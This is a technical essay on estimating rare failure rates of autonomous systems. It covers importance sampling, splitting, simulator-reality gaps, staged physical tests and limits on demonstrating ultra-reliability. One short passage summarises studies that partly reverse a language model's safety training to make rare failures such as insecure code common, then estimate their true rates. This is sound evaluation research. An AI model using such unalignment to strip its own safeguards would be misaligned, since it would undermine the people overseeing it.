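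Here *Nq* is the expected number of failures, so a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, however rare they are. That means 10,000 runs for a failure rate of 1%, 100 million for a rate of one in a million, and 100 billion for one in a billion. If each run takes ten seconds of computing, 100 million runs would occupy a thousand processors for about 12 days, and the makers would have to repeat them after every software update.

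### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* reweights simulated runs in the same way as the correction for extra trials on wet floors. The makers draw situations from a *proposal distribution*, in which dangerous situations are more common than in the operating distribution. If the proposal makes a situation 1,000 times as common, each collision in that situation counts as a thousandth of a collision.

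Write *f*(*x*) for the probability density of situation *x* in the operating distribution and *g*(*x*) for its density in the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by *g* leaves the failure probability unchanged:

$$q = \int_{\text{failures}} f(x)\,dx = \int_{\text{failures}} \frac{f(x)}{g(x)}\,g(x)\,dx$$

The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from *g*, so the makers can estimate it by

$$\hat q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\,x_i \text{ fails}\,]$$

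The ratio *f*/*g* is the run's *likelihood ratio*, or weight. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal gives some probability to every situation in which the robot could fail.

The ideal proposal draws only failing situations, in proportion to how often they really occur. Its density is *f*(*x*)/*q* for failures and zero elsewhere, so every run has a weight of exactly *q*, and a single run would give the right answer. But writing down that density requires knowing *q*, the number the makers are trying to estimate, and exactly which situations fail. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) calls the scheme "de facto impossible" for this reason. Practical methods try to approximate the ideal proposal.

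### An example with one random quantity

Suppose the only thing that varies between runs is the error of the robot's distance sensor. The error follows a normal distribution, and *x* measures it in standard deviations. The robot brakes too late and hits someone whenever the sensor overestimates the distance by more than 4.75 standard deviations, which happens about once in a million runs.

The makers can choose a proposal with the same normal distribution but a mean of *m* instead of zero. The weight of a run is then $e^{-mx+m^2/2}$. With *m* at 4.75, half of all runs end in a collision. A collision at the threshold has a weight of about 13 in a million. A collision one standard deviation beyond it is much less likely in reality and has a weight of about 0.1 in a million.

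| Mean of the proposal | Share of runs that collide | Runs needed for 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain simulation) | One in a million | 98 million |
| 2 | 0.3% | 39,000 |
| 4.75 | 50% | 540 |
| 7 | 98.8% | 6,400 |
| 9.5 | Over 99.999% | 34 million |

Moving the mean to the threshold cuts the number of runs needed by a factor of about 180,000. Moving it twice as far loses nearly all of that saving, even though almost every run then ends in a collision. Most collisions in the operating distribution happen just past 4.75, and a proposal centred on 9.5 almost never draws those. From 10,000 such runs, the estimate would typically be dozens of times too low. The proposal has to produce the likely failures. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that producing more failures does not by itself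 improve the estimate.

### Learning a proposal from the worst runs

The *cross-entropy method* learns a proposal distribution in rounds, because no formula gives the best one for a real simulator. It needs a safety score for each run, such as the robot's closest distance to a person, and a family of distributions to choose from.

In each round, the makers draw a few thousand runs from the current proposal, keep the worst few per cent, and fit the next proposal to those runs, weighted back to the operating distribution. In the sensor example, keeping the worst tenth moves the proposal's mean from 0 to 1.75 in the first round, then to 3.3, 4.8 and 4.9 in the next three. By the third round many runs end in a collision, though the first round probably contained none. The makers then draw new runs from the final proposal and use them to compute the weighted estimate.

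O'Kelly and colleagues used the method in 2018 to test self-driving programs on a simulated stretch of Californian motorway with five other cars. They had learned the other cars' behaviour from recordings of real traffic. They counted a run as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. The learned proposals boxed in the tested car, raised the speed of the cars behind it by 20%, and produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain simulation.

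That is far from the factor of 180,000 in the sensor example. Each motorway run involved about 500 random quantities, and the run's weight is the product of their ratios, so O'Kelly and colleagues kept their proposals close to the original distribution to keep the weights numerically stable. Training also took many runs. The first program they tested, which didn't use a camera, required 100 rounds of 5,000 training runs, followed by 100,000 runs for the estimate. At the rarest threshold, with a probability near one in 100,000, the standard error was 45% of the estimate. Plain simulation with all 600,000 runs would have done about as well. Training is more worthwhile when the makers can reuse it. O'Kelly and colleagues reused their settings for a second program, which steered by camera and took about 15 times as long to simulate, and training for that program took only 20 rounds of 1,000 runs.

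### Reaching a rare failure in stages

*Multilevel splitting* needs no proposal. It breaks one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, applied it to a simulated car changing lanes. For the warehouse robot, it would work like this:

1. Simulate several thousand runs and find the distance that the closest tenth came within, say 80 centimetres.
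2. Discard the other nine tenths.
3. Replace each discarded run with a copy of a surviving one, cut off at the moment it first came within 80 centimetres, and simulate the rest again with fresh sensor noise and fresh movements by the worker.
4. Find the distance that the closest tenth of the new set came within, and repeat until the distance reaches zero.

If a tenth of the runs survive each stage and the sixth stage ends in collisions, the estimate is the product of the six shares:

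$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 10^{-6}$$

Each stage estimates a probability of 10%, which is easy. If the stages were independent, the squared relative error would be the sum of six terms of 9/*N*, where *N* is the number of runs per stage. Getting the relative error down to 10% would then take 5,400 runs per stage, or about 32,000 in all, instead of 100 million. The actual number is higher because copies of the same run resemble each other.

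Copying helps only if something random happens during a run. When the starting situation determines the whole run, engineers use a related method called *subset simulation*. It makes small random changes to the surviving situations and keeps a change only if the new run still comes within the current distance.

Innes and Ramamoorthy argue that splitting suits driving better than importance sampling, because many driving failures build up from small errors over time. In their lane-change tests, splitting gave better estimates than plain simulation or importance sampling, with fewer simulations. But splitting depends on a score that falls steadily as a run gets closer to failure. If a worker steps out from behind a pallet at the last moment, the robot may have had two metres of clearance until then, so the earlier stages will have little basis for choosing which runs to continue.

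*Neural bridge sampling* replaces the hard cut-offs with a penalty that gradually pushes runs towards failure. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) use the slope of the safety score to steer each new set of runs towards danger. They then train a neural network to reshape successive sets so that they overlap, which makes the ratio between their probabilities easier to estimate. They gave each method the same number of simulator calls, between 50,000 and 100,000, and repeated each test ten times.

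| Task | Failure probability | Error, plain | Error, splitting | Error, neural bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial test function | 3.6 in a million | 109% | 13% | 7% |
| Car climbing a hill | 16 in a million | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, first design | 23 in a million | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, second design | 240 in a million | 29% | 12% | 9% |

The hill-climbing car's failures lie in a thin, curved region that is hard to explore by small steps, and splitting did worse there than plain simulation. For the artificial function, plain simulation was also more efficient at failure rates above about one in a thousand, because the staged methods need many runs to get started.

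In the same study, two programs for a racing game had almost the same average score (903 and 899), but one was about 2.6 times as likely as the other to perform disastrously.

### Finding failures in a commercial truck

Most of these tests used simple driving programs. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. In their simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while random errors distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. A standard academic driving model collided in 40.1% of plain runs, while the commercial planner had no collisions in over 2,000 runs.

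Warner and colleagues then trained two search methods on 1,000 runs each and tested them on 300 more. *Adaptive stress testing* rewards a learning program for choosing sensor errors that are likely and cause a collision. It caused a collision in 94.6% of its runs, but nearly all the collisions followed a similar pattern. The other method repeatedly trains a diffusion model, a type of model used in image generators, on the most dangerous error sequences found so far. It caused only nine collisions, but they were more varied and came from much more plausible sensor errors. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. Warner and colleagues attributed the other five to the planner.

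The 94.6% and the 3.1% come from a deliberate search for failures, and the study does not weight them back to a collision probability, so they do not measure how often the planner fails. The 2,000 plain runs produced no collisions, which by the rule of three puts the simulated collision rate below about 0.15%. That bound depends on an assumed model of the sensor's errors, which the researchers set to the worst the sensor's specification allows.

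### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

Suppose the warehouse robot can also fail when its sensor *underestimates* a distance by more than 4.75 standard deviations. It then swerves around an obstacle that isn't there and hits someone beside it. The true collision probability is now two in a million, but the makers know only about late braking, so they keep the proposal centred on +4.75.

Their estimate will be one in a million, half the true value. Its measured relative error will be about 10% after 540 runs and about 1% after 54,000. The results will show no sign of the other kind of collision, because the proposal draws one only about once in $10^{21}$ runs. The estimator is still mathematically unbiased, because a run of the missing kind would have a weight of at least 500 trillion, enough to make up for all the times the estimate was too low, but in practice no such run will happen.

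Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved a general version of this for a normal distribution with failures at both ends. They also tested standard methods on a problem with two random quantities and two separate kinds of failure. A cross-entropy method that could fit only a single bell-shaped proposal found one kind of failure and missed the other. Its estimate was about 50% too low, even though its measured relative error was mostly under 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. A cross-entropy method that could fit two bell shapes did well, but choosing two requires knowing or guessing that there are two kinds of failure.

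The motorway tests may include a case where the proposal missed a kind of danger. O'Kelly and colleagues compared their cross-entropy estimates with plain simulation at eight thresholds, four for each driving program. The cross-entropy estimate was lower at seven of the eight, and for the camera-based program it was between 33% and 56% lower. A missed danger would produce this pattern, but so could chance, since the thresholds for each program share the same runs. Such comparisons are still worth making, because plain simulation can check a proposal at mild thresholds even when the failures of interest are too rare for it to estimate.

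### Bounds that allow for missed failures

One protection is to draw some of the runs from the original operating distribution. In this *defensive* form of importance sampling, a share $\alpha$ of runs comes from the learned proposal and the rest from the operating distribution, so no run can have a weight above $W = 1/(1-\alpha)$. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use that limit to derive an upper confidence bound that holds for any number of runs:

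$$q \;\le\; \hat q + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\,W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}$$

Here $\hat V$ is the measured variance of the weighted outcomes and $\beta$ is the accepted risk of error. A good proposal shrinks the middle term. One test used a simulated drone with a true failure probability of about 1.37% and set $\beta$ to one in a million. A million runs gave a bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain simulation.

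The last term allows for failures that no run has shown. With a 5% risk of error, it is at least 8.6/*N* even when no run fails, whereas the bound from plain simulation would be 3/*N*. So the method helps to estimate a failure rate of around 1%, as in both of the systems that Dietrich and colleagues tested, but it needs at least 8.6 million runs to show that a rate is below one in a million.

Without some assumption about where the failures are, no choice of proposal can bring the bound after *N* clean runs much below 3/*N*, even with a sharper formula. The probabilities in a proposal add up to 100%, as they do in the operating distribution, so a proposal that makes some situations more common must make others less common. If all the failures are among the situations it makes less common, the proposal is no more likely to find them than plain simulation is.

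Arief and colleagues make such an assumption in their method, Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation. They assume that failures are *monotone*, meaning that if the robot fails in one situation, it also fails in every situation at least as extreme in all respects. Suppose only the robot's speed and the wetness of the floor vary. If a run at 2 metres per second on a damp floor ends safely, every slower run on a drier floor must be safe too.

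The first stage simulates a batch of runs and marks every situation milder than a safe run as safe. It counts all other situations as failures, including those whose outcome is unknown. This enlarged failure region contains every true failure, so its probability is at least *q*. But the region's edge is jagged, and each corner adds a separate peak to the proposal. The method therefore trains a neural network to produce a smoother edge, and adjusts the network until its safe region lies entirely within the region already marked as safe.

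In the second stage, an optimisation program finds the most likely point in each part of the enlarged region, and the proposal has a bell curve centred on each one. Importance sampling then estimates the region's probability. This stage needs no simulator runs, because the neural network is used to classify points as inside or outside the region. If the first stage was poor, the region is too large and the bound is high, but still valid.

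Arief and colleagues tried the method on a simulated car following a lead car that changed speed at random 15 times in a minute. The smoothed region had 42 peaks, while the jagged one had 5,644. They needed about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds to check whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million. Plain simulation would have taken 3.7 months.

The guarantee depends on its assumptions, and Arief and colleagues describe even the car-following task as only close to monotone. The warehouse robot would easily violate monotonicity. A faster robot may leave the aisle before the worker steps into it, while a slower one hits the worker. A camera-based policy could detect a worker in dim light but miss the same worker in glare.

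The method also requires the makers to know the distribution of the random inputs, which must be normal or have similarly thin tails. Small errors in that distribution can greatly distort estimates of rare events. In the sensor example, if the true spread of the errors is 10% larger than the makers believe, late braking causes nearly eight collisions per million runs instead of one. Every method that estimates *q* has this weakness, including plain simulation.

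### Rare failures of language models

Testers of language models can sample the real system instead of a simulator, although their prompts may still differ from those it receives in use. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses an altered copy of the model, trained to produce a chosen event more often. For events rarer than one in 10 million, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. The tests used two small models, and most of the events were the appearance of a particular word or word fragment after a fixed prompt, which let the researchers check probabilities as low as one in a billion. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) examines insecure code written by a larger model that had been trained to avoid it. The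 researchers partly reversed that training to make the failures common, then extrapolated back to the original rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count, at rates down to about one in 100,000. Importance sampling from the same altered model was accurate when that model produced the same faulty programs as the original. On one task the altered model produced none of them, and the estimate was 77 times too low. Even the upper end of its 95% interval was 50 times too low.

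## Is the simulator accurate in the rare situations that matter?

Rare-event methods can accurately measure the warehouse robot's simulated collision rate *q*, even when it is one in a million. Estimating the physical rate *p* from *q* also requires knowing whether the real robot collides in the same situations as the simulated one, and at these rates there are hardly any collisions to compare.

### False alarms and missed failures

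Suppose the makers could run every situation both physically and in simulation. A *false alarm* is a situation that ends in a collision only in the simulator, and a *missed failure* is one that ends in a collision only in reality. If *a* and *m* are the probabilities of the two, then

$$p = q - a + m$$

because collisions that happen in both places count equally towards *p* and *q*. Importance sampling and similar methods sharpen the estimate of *q* but provide no information about *a* or *m*.

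False alarms are part of *q*, so they can make the simulator overestimate the failure rate by at most *q*, but missed failures can make it underestimate the rate by far more. Suppose *q* is one in 100,000 and the simulator predicts the right outcome in 99.9% of situations. If the other 0.1% are all missed failures, the physical failure rate is 0.101%, about a hundred times *q*. If *q* were one in a million, the physical rate could be about a thousand times *q* with the same simulator accuracy.

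Suppose a worker in reflective strips crouches in a dim aisle once in 10,000 runs. The simulated cameras always detect the worker, but the real robot hits the worker in a fifth of these runs. The simulator predicts one collision per million runs, but this situation adds another 20 that more simulated runs would never reveal.

Warner and colleagues' search for failures in a commercial truck's planner could have produced both kinds of error. They assumed the worst sensor errors that the specification allows, so some of their simulated collisions may be false alarms, caused by errors that the real sensor never makes. They argue that a truck whose sensor meets the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. But their model draws a new error at each moment, averaging zero, while a real sensor could misplace a vehicle in the same direction for several seconds. Even a smaller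 error of this kind might mislead a planner that copes well with larger random errors.

### What 300 random pairs can show

Suppose the makers run 300 randomly chosen situations both in simulation and in reality and find no missed failure. By the rule of three, *m* is at most 0.99% with 95% confidence. Since *a* cannot be negative, *p* is at most *q* + 0.99%.

| Simulated collision rate | Upper bound on the physical rate |
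|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% |
| One in a million | 0.99% |

Cutting the robot's simulated failure rate from 0.1% to one in a million barely lowers the bound. To show that missed failures are rarer than one in a million, the makers would need about 3 million pairs without a missed failure, which is as many trials as they would need with no simulator. They cannot narrow the search much, because missed failures occur in runs that the simulator predicts will be safe, and at these rates it predicts that nearly all runs will be safe.

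If none of the 300 physical runs ends in a collision, the physical trials alone give a bound of 0.99%, and adding *q* only raises it. The simulator can tighten the bound when failures are common enough to appear in the physical trials and the simulator predicts them. Suppose three of the 300 runs end in collisions, the simulated robot collides in the same three situations, and *q* is 1%. The bound is then 2.0%, compared with 2.6% from the physical trials alone.

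The rectifier, which corrects a simulated average by the average error in the pairs, estimates *m* − *a*. This is the right quantity because disagreements that come from luck alone produce as many false alarms as missed failures on average, so they cancel out. But if the pairs contain no collisions, simulated or physical, the ordinary interval formula fails as it does for physical trials alone. It would give a physical rate of one in a million with no uncertainty from the pairs. In the example of the crouching worker, 300 random pairs have only a 3% chance of including that situation, so they would nearly always agree perfectly even though the true rate is 21 times the simulated one.

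### Control variates for rare failures

Using the simulator as a control variate reduces the number of physical trials by a fraction of about the squared correlation between physical and simulated outcomes. Suppose collisions have a probability of one in a million both physically and in simulation, and half of the physical ones coincide with simulated ones. For events this rare, the correlation is

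$$\rho \approx \frac{\Pr(\text{both collide})}{\sqrt{p\,q}} = \frac{0.5\times 10^{-6}}{10^{-6}} = 0.5$$

The squared correlation is 0.25, so using the simulator reduces the number of physical trials needed by at most a quarter. Estimating *p* with a standard error of 10% of its value would take at least 75 million physical trials, compared with 100 million without the simulator.

Iyanda and Arief (2026) derive a general version of this result in *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations*. The *recall* of a predictor is the share of real failures that it predicts, and its *precision* is the share of its predicted failures that are real. As failures become rarer, the fraction of the variance that a control variate removes approaches recall times precision, provided the precision does not fall towards zero. In the robot example, recall and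 precision are both one half.

They tested this on overloads of the local power grid. A grid simulator stood in for the physical trial, and a program that predicted overloads from temperature, demand forecasts and storms stood in for the simulator. A rule based on temperature alone removed about a quarter of the variance, and a stronger learned predictor removed 60% to 64%, at failure rates from one in 1,000 to one in a million. Even with the stronger predictor, estimating the rarest rate to within 10% at 95% confidence took 150 million runs, compared with 380 million without a predictor.

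The stronger predictor did this well partly because Iyanda and Arief had trained it mostly on extreme days. When they trained it on 10,000 ordinary days, it removed 34% of the variance at a failure rate of one in 1,000, 5% at one in 10,000, and none below that. A correction learned from randomly chosen robot trials would probably fail in the same way, because those trials include few or no dangerous situations. The grid was also a favourable case, since the predictor's inputs covered most of what caused an overload. When they doubled the part the inputs didn't cover, the most variance any predictor could remove fell from 64% to 38%.

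A simulator that closely predicts how near the robot comes to people may still predict few of its collisions. Iyanda and Arief prove that if the severity of a run and the simulator's prediction of it follow a joint normal distribution, the benefit of using the prediction disappears as failures become rarer, unless the two are perfectly correlated. The table applies that model to the robot's clearance from people, where a collision is any clearance below a fixed threshold.

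| Correlation between physical and simulated clearance | Collisions that coincide, at a rate of 1% | Collisions that coincide, at one in a million | Largest saving at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 54% | 26% | 7% |
| 0.98 | 79% | 62% | 38% |
| 0.995 | 89% | 81% | 65% |

The last row uses the correlation that Luo and colleagues found for cars' closest distances at intersections. Under this model, the simulator would still miss about a fifth of one-in-a-million collisions. Real clearances may not follow a normal distribution, so the figures are illustrations of how fast agreement can fade rather than estimates for any particular robot.

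The method also needs some observed failures. With only about two overloads, the control variate could increase the variance, and its confidence intervals contained the true rate too rarely. Iyanda and Arief recommend waiting for about 20 failures. At one collision in a million runs, that would take the warehouse robot about 20 million physical trials.

### Staging dangerous situations

The makers can get much more from their 300 trials by setting up dangerous situations on purpose. Suppose they define a region of the operating distribution, such as "a worker in reflective strips crouches in a dim aisle", that occurs in a share *w* of runs. The physical collision rate is then

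$$p = w\,p_{\text{inside}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{outside}}$$

If *w* is one in 10,000 and 300 trials inside the region all end safely, $p_{\text{inside}}$ is at most 0.99%, so the region contributes at most 0.99 collisions per million runs. It would take about 3 million random trials to reach the same bound.

Staging also exposes the hidden fault. If the real robot hits the crouching worker a fifth of the time, 300 staged trials would produce about 60 collisions with the dummy. The makers could then fix the cameras and run a new set of trials.

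If a region covers a fraction *w* of runs, *n* safe trials there bound its contribution to the collision rate at about 3*w*/*n*, so a wider region needs more trials to reach the same bound. For a region that covers one run in 100, 300 safe trials give a bound of about one collision in 10,000 runs. A region that occurs less than once in a million runs needs no trials to support a one-in-a-million claim, because it contributes less than one collision in a million runs even if the robot always fails there.

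To do this calculation, the makers need to know *w*. They can estimate it from recordings of the warehouse, as with the share of untested situations, but they need many recordings. Suppose they find 10 such encounters in records of 100,000 runs. With the 5% risk of error split equally between the frequency and the trials, *w* is at most 1.8 in 10,000 and $p_{\text{inside}}$ is at most 1.2%. The region's contribution is then at most 2.2 in a million, more than double the figure for a known frequency. Ten robots making 200 runs a day each would need 50 days to produce the recordings. The frequency can also change with the policy, since a robot that takes different routes will meet crouching workers more or less often.

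The bound also rises if the trials leave out some kinds of situation inside the region. For example, if a tenth of real encounters involve low sun through a loading door and the makers never stage such an encounter, the bound on the region's contribution rises to about 11 in a million.

The makers still need a separate argument for runs outside the region. If they run all 300 trials inside it, they test none of the conditions found in the other 9,999 of every 10,000 runs. Splitting the trials equally gives a bound of about 2% on the failure rate outside, so the overall claim is no better than before. For some of the robot's work, they could argue from its speed and measured stopping distance that it cannot reach anyone, but this assumes the brakes work. Elsewhere they may have only the simulator's prediction that nothing goes wrong, which is least useful for dangers they didn't foresee.

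The makers can use the simulator to help choose regions. Besides situations where it predicts a collision, they should include near misses and conditions that it is known to model badly, such as wet floors and reflective clothing.

### A real car among simulated traffic

The most ambitious staged tests put a real car on a track among simulated ones, so that a crash damages nothing. The method was first developed entirely in simulation. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, built simulated motorway traffic from recordings of real drivers. At critical moments, they made one nearby car more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in, then weighted the results to reflect how often such manoeuvres occur naturally. Changing fewer than 2% of the nearby cars' manoeuvres cut the number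 of tests by factors of about 500 and 6,000 for two simulated driving programs.

Their estimates agreed with plain simulation of the same traffic, which supports the value of *q*. The evidence that *q* matches reality is weaker. They compared the cars' speeds and the gaps between them in the simulation with those in the recordings, but these measures describe everyday driving, and crashes depend on rare manoeuvres. The recordings covered only dry roads in daylight, and the tests did not include the car's perception.

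In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues tested a real Lincoln saloon running open-source driving software on a motorway track and an urban track in Michigan. As it drove, a simulator moved virtual cars around it and sent it their positions. They estimated the crash rate to within 30% after 156 tests on the motorway track and 117 on the urban one. They calculate that ordinary testing would have taken 25 million and 21 million tests respectively.

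Those figures imply a crash probability of about one in a million per test. If 156 random tests had all ended safely, the upper bound on that probability would have been 1.9%. The estimate is much more precise because the traffic model supplies the frequency of every dangerous manoeuvre, much as recordings supply *w* for the warehouse. Any error in that model therefore affects the estimate. The researchers simplified the traffic for the track tests because even the accelerated method would otherwise have needed around 10,000 laps.

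The estimate also depends on crashes coming from the manoeuvres the method makes more common. Suppose a software fault made the car crash in one test out of 10,000, whatever the other cars did. There is a 98% chance that 156 tests would not reveal the fault, yet it would make the true crash rate over 80 times higher.

These tests replace simulated steering, braking and computing delays with real ones, which removes several sources of missed failures. Other drivers' behaviour is still simulated, and so is much of what the car senses, because it received the virtual cars' positions directly instead of detecting them. A warehouse version, with the real robot in an empty aisle and virtual workers around it, would test the robot's brakes on a wet floor. But if the robot also received the workers' positions directly, the test would miss its trouble with reflective strips.

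### Replaying simulated failures on hardware

The makers could also take simulated collisions and stage the same situations with the real robot. If they choose the collisions in proportion to how often they would occur in use, the share that also happen in reality estimates the simulator's precision. The physical collision rate is related to it by

$$p = q \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

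because *q* times precision and *p* times recall are both the probability of a collision in both places.

Suppose *q* is one in a million and 20 of 50 replayed collisions also happen in physical trials, so precision is about 40%. If the simulator predicts every physical collision, *p* is 0.4 in a million. If it predicts only one in 100 physical collisions, *p* is 40 in a million. Replays don't measure recall, so they can show that the robot is at least somewhat dangerous but cannot show that it is safe.

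*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) is an early study of this kind. The team described driving scenarios and safety requirements in a formal language, used simulation to generate and select test cases, and ran those cases with a real autonomous vehicle at a test facility. They concluded that simulation can be effective at identifying cases worth running on a track. As with the truck tests, though, the cases were chosen deliberately, so the results can reveal faults but can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

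More recent methods choose new tests based on the physical results so far. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses "proxy" for the system that is easier to test and "target" for the other. Its method trains a model on the target results so far, corrects the model's predictions with proxy results, and picks new tests that look likely to fail and differ from earlier ones. It can therefore find failures that the proxy misses. In one task, where both systems were simulators, it found scenes in which a robot arm grasped a can in the proxy but failed to in the target.

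Only one of their four tasks used a physical robot. They gave a four-legged robot 30 different speed commands, ten chosen at random and 20 by the method, and counted a failure when its speed was too far from the command. About 60% of the tests found failures and 20% found the most severe ones, compared with 50% and zero for a competing method. These results come from only two repetitions. The simulated and real robots also used different walking controllers, so the comparison reflects the change of controller as well as the gap between simulation and reality. Some failures happened because the robot's obstacle avoidance stopped it near the boxes around the test area, which would be correct behaviour in a warehouse.

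Parashar and colleagues also report the correlation between the proxy's scores and the model's predictions for the target in the regions where failures occurred. The correlation was about 0.5 when the target was a set of real road photographs and the proxy was a synthetic copy of them. In that case, using the proxy raised the share of tests that found a failure from 17% to 24%. The correlation was about 0.15 when the target was a driving simulation and the proxy was a simpler version of it. In that case, the method found slightly more failures without the proxy, but they were less varied. If the proxy's scores correlated equally well with the target's actual outcomes, a control variate would save about 25% of the tests in the first case and 2% in the second.

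Very little published evidence shows how accurate simulators are for rare failures. None of these studies measures the share of physical failures that a simulator misses when failures are anywhere near as rare as one in a million. The 30 runs of the four-legged robot and the early track study are useful for finding faults, but far too small to measure that share.

Measuring recall requires a sample of physical failures. If the makers had records of ten real collisions and the simulator reproduced eight, recall would be at least 49% with 95% confidence, and *p* could be at most about twice *q*. These bounds hold only if the ten are a random sample of this robot's collisions and the engineers did not use them to improve the simulator. If the robot collides once in a million runs, it would need about 10 million runs to produce ten collisions.

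## Can testing ever bound rare catastrophic failures?

Simulated runs cannot show how often a real machine fails in ways the simulator misses. Showing with 95% confidence that such failures occur at a rate below $p_0$ per run takes about $3/p_0$ physical runs without a failure. A large fleet of warehouse robots could complete 3 million runs in a few years, enough to bound the collision rate at one in a million if no collisions occur. For much rarer failures, engineers have looked for ways to reduce the number of runs needed, such as extrapolating from near misses or from bugs already fixed.

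### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators expect the most critical functions of an airliner to fail no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers call this level of reliability *ultra-reliability*. The warehouse robot's target of one collision in a million runs is far easier. At 200 runs a day, that is one collision every 120,000 hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to demonstrate ultra-reliability by testing. They treat the software as a black box that receives a stream of inputs and occasionally gives a wrong output. If it fails once in a billion hours on average, a tester would have to wait about 114,000 years to see a failure with one copy running, or 11,400 years with ten. Their own example, one failure in a billion ten-hour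 missions, is ten times stricter and would take 1.14 million years on one machine.

These are average waiting times for a single failure, and one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one failure per billion hours, the tester needs 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

Speeding up the test helps only for some software. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a day and a computer can check each input in a tenth of a second, testing to their stricter requirement takes 1.3 years instead of 1.14 million. An emergency stop that rarely has to act comes close to this case. Flight controls and the warehouse robot's policy read ten or more inputs a second, so there is little idle time to skip. Someone also has to decide whether each output was correct, which can take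 longer than producing it.

### Extrapolating from the bugs already fixed

Testers usually repair a program when it fails, and the repaired program fails less often. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to this improvement and uses the curve to predict the failure rate after the latest repair, before anyone has tested the repaired version at length.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated failure rates from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair, 11% after the second and 0.08% after the sixth. A straight line through the logarithms of the six rates implies that each repair divides the failure rate by about four. For a program that reads ten inputs a second, their requirement means fewer than 3 failures in a million billion inputs, which the line reaches after 23 repairs.

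But a tester can repair a bug only after it has caused a failure, and the last bugs rarely cause one. The model predicts that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even for a slow system that gets one input a minute, tested a thousand times faster than real time, finding the last bug would take 19 to 66 years.

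The program would probably need more than the 17 further repairs implied by the line, because most of the improvement came from the second and third repairs. The next three each divided the failure rate by only about 1.5, and at that pace the program would need about 65 more. Six measurements between 98% and 0.08% are also a weak basis for predicting a rate a hundred billion times lower.

### Redundant versions that fail together

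Aircraft designers get very low failure rates from ordinary hardware by installing spares. If three computers vote on every output, the two working ones outvote a single broken one. Separate power supplies and casings make it reasonable to assume that the computers break down independently, so engineers can multiply their failure probabilities.

A bug in the software defeats this arrangement, because all three copies contain it. The proposed remedy was to have three teams each write the program from the same specification. Write $E_1$, $E_2$ and $E_3$ for the events that each version fails on a given input. The vote goes wrong if at least two fail together:

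$$P_{\text{sys}} = P(E_1 \wedge E_2) + P(E_1 \wedge E_3) + P(E_2 \wedge E_3) - 2P(E_1 \wedge E_2 \wedge E_3)$$

Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and the system fails when any two fail together. If the failures are independent, each pair fails together once in a trillion inputs, so the system fails on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, that is about one failure in 90 million hours, and testers could support that figure by measuring only each version's failure rate. If the versions always fail on the same inputs, the system fails about once in 280 hours.

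Independence is doubtful because different programmers tend to find the same things difficult. Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and each version fails only in a random tenth of those. Each version then fails in one situation out of 1,000. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together once in a million situations, but they do so once in 10,000. The second version is still worth having because it cuts failures by a factor of ten, but multiplying the two rates would suggest a factor of a thousand. The warehouse robot has the same problem if its makers add a second person-detector and reflective strips confuse both.

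The best-known experiment on this question, by Knight and Leveson, compared 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on about 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers confirmed the result.

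Those programs were much less reliable than flight software, so the experiment doesn't prove that better programs would fail together as often. Butler and Finelli reply that no experiment could show that better programs fail independently. Each joint probability in the formula is at most $P_{\text{sys}}$, so if the system is ultra-reliable, joint failures are too rare to observe. In their example, versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures, and a tester who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

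They conclude that engineers must either accept requirements that tests can measure or give up on demonstrating reliability by experiment, and they find neither option appealing.

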